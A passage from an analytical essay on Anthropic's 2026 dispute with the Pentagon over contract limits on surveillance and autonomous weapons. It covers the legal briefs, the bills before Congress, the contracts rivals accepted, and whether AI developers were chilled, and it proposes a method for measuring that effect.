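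Parnell may have been sincere. He may have used "mass surveillance" to mean listening to calls without a warrant, while the ACLU uses it to mean assembling profiles from data that anyone can buy. No statute defines the term, so both sides can oppose mass surveillance and still disagree about what the Pentagon may do. The groups' worst examples are more than ten years old, and Congress has tightened some rules since. But when the groups filed their brief in March 2026, no federal statute stopped agencies from buying the data.

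### What a contract can do for people who never signed it

Suppose a Pentagon analyst wants Claude to profile everyone in Ohio whose phone has been near an Army depot in the past year. The department's lawyers might well approve, since the data was for sale. Anthropic's terms would still have forbidden the search, at least if it counted as mass surveillance, but terms allowing "all lawful uses" would let the analyst go ahead.

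The people whose data is searched have no say either way. They would probably never learn of the search, and a court would probably dismiss any challenge they brought for lack of standing. The company that sells the model may be the only party outside the government able to object.

This safeguard is fragile because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it depended on officials to honour the contract or on an insider to report a breach. The company also decides which uses to prohibit. The ACLU and CDT cite press reports that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 of that law allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government has nearly 300,000 targets under Section 702 and keeps the messages of Americans who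 write to them. Those Americans might call this mass surveillance, but Anthropic's restriction apparently did not cover it.

One company's restriction also does little if a rival will sell without it. The Pentagon has moved most of its classified work to other suppliers. If they allow any lawful use, Anthropic's refusal does not make Americans any safer.

If every company stopped offering such limits, those people would lose a check that does not depend on the government's own reading of the law. They would also lose a source of warning. Amodei told the public in his February statement that the Pentagon wanted no exception for surveillance. A company that quietly signed would have had little reason to mention this.

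### The fear for public debate

FIRE says public debate matters most when government policy could profoundly affect society, as it clearly could with military AI. NPR reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, similarly warned Judge Lin in July that the government's measures threatened to "chill speech and debate on a very important issue".

FIRE considers the case part of a wider pattern. It cites the administration's sanctions against Harvard, which Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem described as a warning to all universities. It also cites officials' efforts to get online platforms to remove people who shared sightings of immigration officers. In April 2026, a federal judge in Illinois found that those people were likely to prove unconstitutional coercion.

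The ACLU and CDT point out that surveillance itself can also silence people. Those who think the government is always watching become less willing to join unpopular groups or to read and write about sensitive subjects. If the groups are right, punishing a company for resisting surveillance could silence the company first and later the people its refusal would have protected. Those people would be silenced only if the surveillance took place, or if they believed it did.

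### Who supports Anthropic in court

The coalition behind Anthropic is politically broad. FIRE and EFF filed with the libertarian Cato Institute and with Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that calls its aims progressive. The D.C. Circuit docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the American Federation of Teachers, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the government had violated the First Amendment, according to BCLP (2026), the law firm that drafted its brief. Only Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed on the Pentagon's side.

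Most of these supporters object to how the government treated Anthropic, without necessarily sharing the company's views on autonomous weapons. The ACLU and CDT expressly left weapons out of their brief. Trade associations also have members that sell to the government and don't want the same treatment. The imbalance in briefs doesn't measure public opinion, because the government has its own lawyers and people who agree with it have less reason to file.

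### The case against a private veto

Critics mainly argue that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide military policy. Generals answer to the defence secretary, who answers to the President, who answers to voters, while nobody elected Amodei. Thayer says "profit-seeking corporations" should not set the terms of war. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) adds that a company cannot present itself as indispensable to the country's future and then claim a right to decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

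This argument does not depend on trusting Trump or Hegseth. Suppose another supplier, just as sincere as Anthropic, barred the military from using its model to help defend Taiwan. Many people who admire Anthropic's stand would be appalled, but the supplier would be claiming the same right.

The critics also point to practical problems during operations. Suppose someone attacks a military base in Texas, and officers want Claude to examine data from every phone nearby that week. This might be mass surveillance of Americans or an ordinary investigation, and lawyers could argue for either. The officers would not want to settle the question with a supplier while the attackers were still at large. AFPI argues that a supplier's power to withhold or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A senior defence official told Reuters that overly strict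 contract limits could "threaten military missions", as quoted by Townhall (2026).

Finally, contracts are a poor way to protect anyone's rights. A company can give up a restriction after a change of owner or a bad quarter, and the people it protected can't vote on the decision or appeal it. Anthropic itself dropped most of its restrictions during the talks. Some of Anthropic's allies share this concern. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes the California ruling but complains that Americans must rely on "the whims of private companies" and "closed-door contract negotiations".

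Anthropic's supporters have a good objection to the word "veto", since a supplier whose customer can leave controls only its own product. "The Department of War could just stop using Claude," Lin wrote in March, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit much the same, according to Bloomberg Government.

But the Pentagon needs time to replace a supplier. It was still moving its classified work off Claude more than six months after its break with Anthropic, and a commander who depends on Claude in the meantime cannot simply switch it off. O'Neill relies on this point when she describes companies that become "materially intertwined" with national security operations. Yet the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits when it adopted Claude, and then let itself become dependent on it. It could avoid the problem in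 future by settling terms before a model enters a critical system and requiring long notice before a supplier withdraws.

The accountability argument also has a weakness, because voters can judge only what they know about. Elected presidents were in charge throughout the NSA's collection of phone records, but the public could not hold them responsible for a secret programme. Even one of the law's main drafters in Congress said the collection went far beyond what the law was meant to allow. AFPI is right that public officials should decide these questions, but officials who decide in secret are not accountable to voters in the way AFPI assumes.

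The case against a private veto is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer knows how its model fails, but it can advise the Pentagon about those failures, and the military has its own strong reasons to avoid weapons that hit the wrong target. In domestic surveillance, officials decide how much they may learn about the voters who are supposed to supervise them, which gives them more reason to interpret their own powers broadly and makes an outside check more valuable.

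### Why both sides point to Congress

The two sides agree on more than their court filings suggest. Thayer accepts that courts can review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may buy from another supplier.

AFPI's demand for accountable decision-makers also supports legislation, since members of Congress are elected and a statute is public and binds every supplier. The civil-liberties groups want legislation. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU said Anthropic had been right to speak out but that Congress "must step up to protect us from mass spying". EFF accuses Congress of abdicating its responsibility. Newswav reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" on their use of AI and that both parties in Congress were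 to blame.

A statute would settle much of the contract dispute. If Congress banned a use of AI, a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer permit it. The Pentagon could keep its standard term, and suppliers would not need to negotiate an exception. If Parnell's account is accurate, the ban would not stop the Pentagon from doing anything it wants to do.

### The bills before Congress

By 11 March 2026, Senate Democrats were drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Three of them later introduced separate bills. The ACLU and CDT also support an older proposal to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

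| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Limit the Pentagon's use of AI in nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Introduced on 17 March 2026 and sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Give a named human commander final authority over force used by AI-enabled weapons, and require records for later review | Introduced on 8 June 2026 |
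| Gillibrand's bill | Bar the Pentagon from using AI for nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and most fully autonomous weapons | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain | The House passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it |

Senator Slotkin's bill comes closest to Anthropic's two restrictions. According to *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (Senator Slotkin's office, 2026), it would stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. It would also ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, a decision that *AI Guardrails Act* (Senator Slotkin's office, 2026) says should remain with the President.

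The surveillance clause would require an individual legal basis for monitoring anyone in the United States, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. Officials who wanted to profile every phone owner near an Ohio depot could hardly meet that requirement. But the bill covers only the Pentagon, while immigration agencies and the FBI buy similar data. The weapons clause is weaker because the defence secretary could waive the ban in writing. The secretary could not delegate that power, but Hegseth, who demanded that Anthropic remove its restriction, could use it himself.

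Slotkin's limits have a better chance in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, than as a separate bill. In June she said they were in the Senate committee's base text, the draft members start from. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. This is her own reading, but it is better evidence of Republican support than the separate bill, for which AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors from either party.

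The full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must still agree on one text, and provisions often change or disappear at that stage. Sponsors of separate bills will have to start again if those bills have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

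The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would restrict the data rather than the AI. It would apply to police and immigration agencies as well as the Pentagon, and it would still matter if an agency built its own model and had no supplier to object. But it would not restrict what the government does with messages it has already collected under Section 702.

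## Does the evidence show that AI developers have been chilled?

The government's measures clearly cost Anthropic business and frightened its customers. There is much weaker evidence that any AI developer kept quiet or dropped a safety commitment out of fear. Several of Anthropic's rivals have accepted the contract term it refused, but they had ordinary commercial reasons, and two openly opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic.

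### What the measures cost Anthropic

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. The company said in evidence to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that these customers expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with it. Investors raised similar concerns. Before Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, defence contractors that used Claude in government work had begun to review their reliance on it, and many were looking for ways to end it.

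One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". That figure is a forecast by a company with an interest in a high number, and the injunction came before anyone could test it.

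None of this shows that anyone stopped speaking. A contractor that drops Claude is protecting its own sales and may have had no opinion to suppress. Other developers can see from Anthropic's losses what a refusal might cost them, which makes deterrence more plausible. But they may speak despite that risk, and the losses don't show whether any of them have held back.

### Predictions of a chill

A brief from the Industry Trade Associations (2026), four groups that represent technology companies, describes the burden on contractors in much more detail than the effects on speech. Contractors had to find everywhere Claude had been used in their Pentagon work, but they often could not identify code it had helped to write. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but the associations say it wanted contractors to start complying within days or weeks. Some members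 expected to need at least six months to replace Claude.

On speech, the brief mostly describes what could happen. It says that uncertainty about commercial terms "could chill" members' ability to offer products to the government, and that companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. Its argument about members' First Amendment rights takes up about a page and describes no company that withheld a statement or removed a restriction. Although such a company would probably not want its name in a court filing, the associations could have described its decision without naming it, as they did with the costs of compliance.

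The 38 AI employees who supported Anthropic are better placed to notice a change in how people in their field talk. They warned that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology's dangers. But they first filed on 9 March, ten days after Trump's post, which was too soon for anyone to have observed a lasting change. Lin's order does not report any conversation or publication they said had been abandoned.

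The signatories are also a poor sample because they exclude anyone too frightened to sign. Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, wrote that he had considered the possible repercussions for his career, expected them to be small, and signed. A colleague with a less secure job, or one who needed a security clearance, might have weighed the same risk and declined, but nobody has counted how many people did.

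Lin wrote in a heading of her order that the measures "have chilled speech", but in the text below it she described them as "risking significant chilling effects". The difference did not affect her ruling, because the legal test did not require her to decide whether anyone had actually stopped speaking.

### The terms Anthropic's rivals accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The company also announced three "red lines" against using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, with safety software it controls and its own security-cleared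 staff involved.

The contract is weaker than the red lines. It bars the Pentagon from letting a model independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon could change its policies later. OpenAI replied that the contract fixes the standards as they stand today. The published text supports OpenAI's claim better for weapons, where it cites a directive by date, than for surveillance, where it refers to "applicable DoD directives".

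OpenAI announced stricter terms on 2 March after widespread criticism, as The Intercept (2026) reported. They prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This amendment is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's punishment had frightened every other supplier into silence. Three days after that punishment, OpenAI asked for a written limit on surveillance and got one. According to Irpan's summary of Amodei's leaked memorandum, Anthropic's talks had failed over a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, which is nearly the same subject. The Pentagon may have been more flexible with a company it was not angry with. It may also have thought that words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate"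 left it enough latitude.

Google followed in April with a deal for classified work that allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that legal experts considered the deal's terms weaker than OpenAI's.

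| Subject | OpenAI's terms | Google's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | The contract prohibits deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | The contract says the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance, but experts see no enforceable duty |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where existing rules require human control | The models "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight, again with no enforceable duty |
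| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and unpublished clauses could weaken its assurances. Nolan also lists xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted terms similar to those Anthropic refused.

Fear may have contributed to these deals. By April, Google's executives had seen the government punish Anthropic, the one supplier that held out. Nolan, a journalist, observed that Google could defend its decision by arguing that refusing might bring "significant legal and business risks". This is the closest link between Anthropic's punishment and a rival's contract, but Google did not give that explanation itself.

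The timing suggests that rivals were willing to work with the Pentagon before the government punished Anthropic. If Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, they had no objection to drop, though he was bargaining and may have exaggerated. OpenAI must have been negotiating before Trump posted his order, although perhaps not before Hegseth's threat. OpenAI said it wanted to give the military strong AI models and to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI companies. Its wish to de-escalate could reflect fear, or ambition after seeing a competitor lose its place.

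Hegseth's January memorandum also required the term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that wanted the work had to accept the term, even if it was sure that refusing would bring no further punishment.

### Policies that companies had already changed

Developers had been loosening their limits on military work for two years before the dispute, so Anthropic's punishment in 2026 cannot explain those earlier decisions. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

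Competition can explain much of the trend. Military customers had begun to buy general-purpose AI, and a developer with a strict policy would leave the business to its rivals. Some executives also seem to believe in the work. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). An executive who thinks elected officials should decide how the military uses AI has not been chilled by accepting their terms.

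Comparing public usage policies from before and after February 2026 would reveal little about pressure from the Pentagon, because a company can leave its public policy unchanged and grant an exception in a government contract. Anthropic did this long before the dispute, when it gave Pentagon users fewer restrictions than commercial customers. A researcher who read only OpenAI's red lines would miss how narrowly its contract defines the ban on directing weapons.

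Anthropic changed one of its main commitments during the dispute. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, the company published a revision that dropped its promise to pause training more capable models if it did not have adequate safety measures ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also cited the government's slow progress on AI safety.

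The revision is poor evidence of a chilling effect, although its date looks suspicious. Work on a policy of that length almost certainly began well before Hegseth set his deadline. The Pentagon was demanding changes to a contract, and a promise about training did not restrict its use of Claude, so dropping that promise would have been a strange way to appease Hegseth. Two days after the revision, Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions that the Pentagon did care about. Kaplan's explanation also fits the wider pattern of companies abandoning limits that their rivals do not share.

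### Companies and employees that kept talking

Anthropic has not gone silent. It kept its two restrictions, sued the government in two courts, and continued to campaign. By October it was circulating its own AI bill in Congress. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one under consideration. That could be a sign of caution, but companies often prefer mild regulation of themselves even without government pressure.

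A D.C. Circuit panel wrote in its order of 8 April, which is on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the case. The panel added that the harm Anthropic faced seemed mainly financial. Anthropic had sued only a month earlier, and the judges made no finding about other companies.

There is one small sign that Anthropic softened its tone. On 5 March, Amodei publicly apologised for how he had written an angry memorandum to staff, which a news site had published. He might have been worried about the Pentagon, but the memorandum also insulted a competitor, and that was reason enough to apologise once it leaked. He did not withdraw the restrictions, and the company sued four days later.

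Refusing the Pentagon may even have helped Anthropic with the public. The D.C. Circuit panel cited Amodei's remark to staff that the company's app had risen to second in the app store. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a November securities filing. Rivals that see Anthropic prosper after defying the Pentagon may be less afraid to do the same.

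Lin had good reason to discount Anthropic's growth after her March injunction, because it had blocked the measures challenged in her court. But the Section 4713 designation remained in force throughout, so the figures show that Anthropic could grow while shut out of Pentagon contracts, though not how it would have fared if contractors had also been forbidden to do any business with it.

Microsoft (2026) also supported Anthropic, filing a brief in its own name on 10 March that backed Anthropic's request for an emergency order against the measures. Microsoft sells a great deal to the government, so it had more to lose than most. OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and that it had told the government so. But both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Companies may therefore feel free to criticise the government while still giving it the contract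 it wants. We would expect this if government pressure deters safety commitments more easily than speech.

Employees of rival companies spoke out more boldly than their employers did. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused, according to Nolan. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among those who signed the court brief. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the first version of the contract left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. When Google signed its own deal in April, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind called the company's terms "shameful" in a public post.

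These people faced different risks from a company's. The Pentagon could cancel Google's contract, but it had no equally simple way to punish an individual researcher, and researchers with scarce skills can find other jobs. Where Google's staff held back, they may have feared Google more than the government. A DeepMind researcher would speak to Nolan only anonymously, and a former employee told her that the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protests.

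Company leaders have also supported slowing AI development, a sensitive position under an administration that wanted the United States to move faster. Their statements were public enough that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down, the Associated Press reported. Such statements are good evidence that companies have not generally gone silent on AI safety. They are weaker evidence about speech on military uses, where officials had punished someone. The lawsuit could make executives more careful, but that pressure would come from private plaintiffs rather than the government.

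### Why silence leaves few traces

A decision not to publish an essay or write a safety policy rarely leaves a record. Years later, even the executive who made the decision may not remember how much the government influenced her.

Fear can also change what a company says without stopping it from speaking. A developer may replace "we will not permit" with "our models are not intended for", as in Google's contract. But lawyers prefer vague promises for many reasons, and readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether a company's lawyers were thinking of the Pentagon, a consumer lawsuit or a difficult customer.

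Some companies limit their military work without saying so publicly. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal became public only in April, when Bloomberg reported it on the day Google confirmed its classified deal, according to The Next Web. Google was evidently still willing to refuse military work. It may have kept quiet to avoid annoying the Pentagon, or because companies rarely announce the contests they leave.

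### How researchers measured the effect of surveillance

Researchers have had more success measuring chilling effects among large numbers of internet users. When Edward Snowden's leaks began in June 2013, websites and search engines were already recording what people read and searched for, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after without asking anyone whether they were afraid.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Visits had been rising before June 2013, then fell suddenly and continued to decline. The drop was roughly 20 to 30%, depending on how it is measured. Penney found no similar fall in the groups of less sensitive articles he used for comparison.

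The sudden break and the comparison groups make a chilling effect a reasonable explanation, but they don't prove it. Interest in terrorism depends heavily on the news, so visits to an article can surge after an attack and drop the next month. The figures also covered English-language readers around the world, many of whom may have paid little attention to Snowden. Penney could see that visits had fallen, but he couldn't identify anyone who had stayed away or ask them why.

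In an early version of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government or to embarrass them. After Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 points on Google's 0-to-100 index.

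That is a small average effect, and it may hide large changes by a few people. The index measures a term's relative popularity, so it does not show how many searches disappeared. Some users may have switched to a search engine that promised more privacy. Their searches would be missing from Google's data even though they were still looking for the same things.

These studies support the general claim that people avoid lawful activity when they think the government is watching. They are much weaker evidence about AI developers. A Wikipedia reader gives up very little by skipping an article, while a company that drops a safety commitment may lose staff and customers or gain a large contract. The researchers also had data on millions of small decisions, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and each revises its main policies perhaps once or twice a year.

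### A possible study of AI companies

A researcher could still apply the method by comparing companies that depend heavily on federal revenue with companies that do not. If the punishment of Anthropic frightened suppliers, the first group should have weakened its public commitments more than the second after 27 February 2026. To have enough cases, the study would need perhaps a few hundred software companies that publish rules for the use of AI, not just the leading developers.

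The researcher would collect old and new versions of each company's policies and have readers count the firm restrictions in them, without telling the readers which companies had federal contracts. The estimated effect would be

effect = (*H*<sub>after</sub> − *H*<sub>before</sub>) − (*L*<sub>after</sub> − *L*<sub>before</sub>)

where *H* is the average number of restrictions at companies with high federal revenue and *L* is the average at companies with low federal revenue. Suppose that the first group went from ten restrictions to seven and the second from ten to nine. The estimated effect would be (7 − 10) − (9 − 10), or a loss of two restrictions per company. Subtracting the change in the second group removes trends that affect everyone, such as a general loss of interest in AI safety.

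The comparison works only if the two groups' policies would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is doubtful. Companies that sell to the government compete for military work, and some, including OpenAI and Google, had begun to loosen their rules long before 2026. The researcher would need several years of earlier policies to check whether the two groups' rules were already diverging.

The effects of Hegseth's contract rule are harder to separate from those of the punishment, because he announced the rule on 9 January, only seven weeks earlier, and it affected the same companies. A supplier that never worried about being blacklisted may still have dropped a restriction in April because the Pentagon would not buy with the restriction in place. The study would then wrongly count an ordinary sales decision as evidence of fear.

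A researcher could try to separate them by measuring speech unrelated to a sale. Companies often submit public comments on proposed regulations, for example on immigration or energy. If those with large federal contracts became less critical of the administration on such subjects after February, the "all lawful uses" term could not easily explain the change. The researcher could also check whether criticism recovered after Lin's injunction in March and declined again after the D.C. Circuit's decision in September. But trade associations write many of these comments, and a company can criticize the administration through an association instead of in its own name.

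Developers in the comparison group may have been frightened too. The export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market in June did not depend on any federal contract, so a developer with no government customers also had reason to be careful. If both groups became more cautious, subtracting one group's change from the other's would hide much of the effect, and a result near zero would not rule out a chilling effect.

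The study would also miss exceptions in classified contracts and policies that a new company decided never to write.
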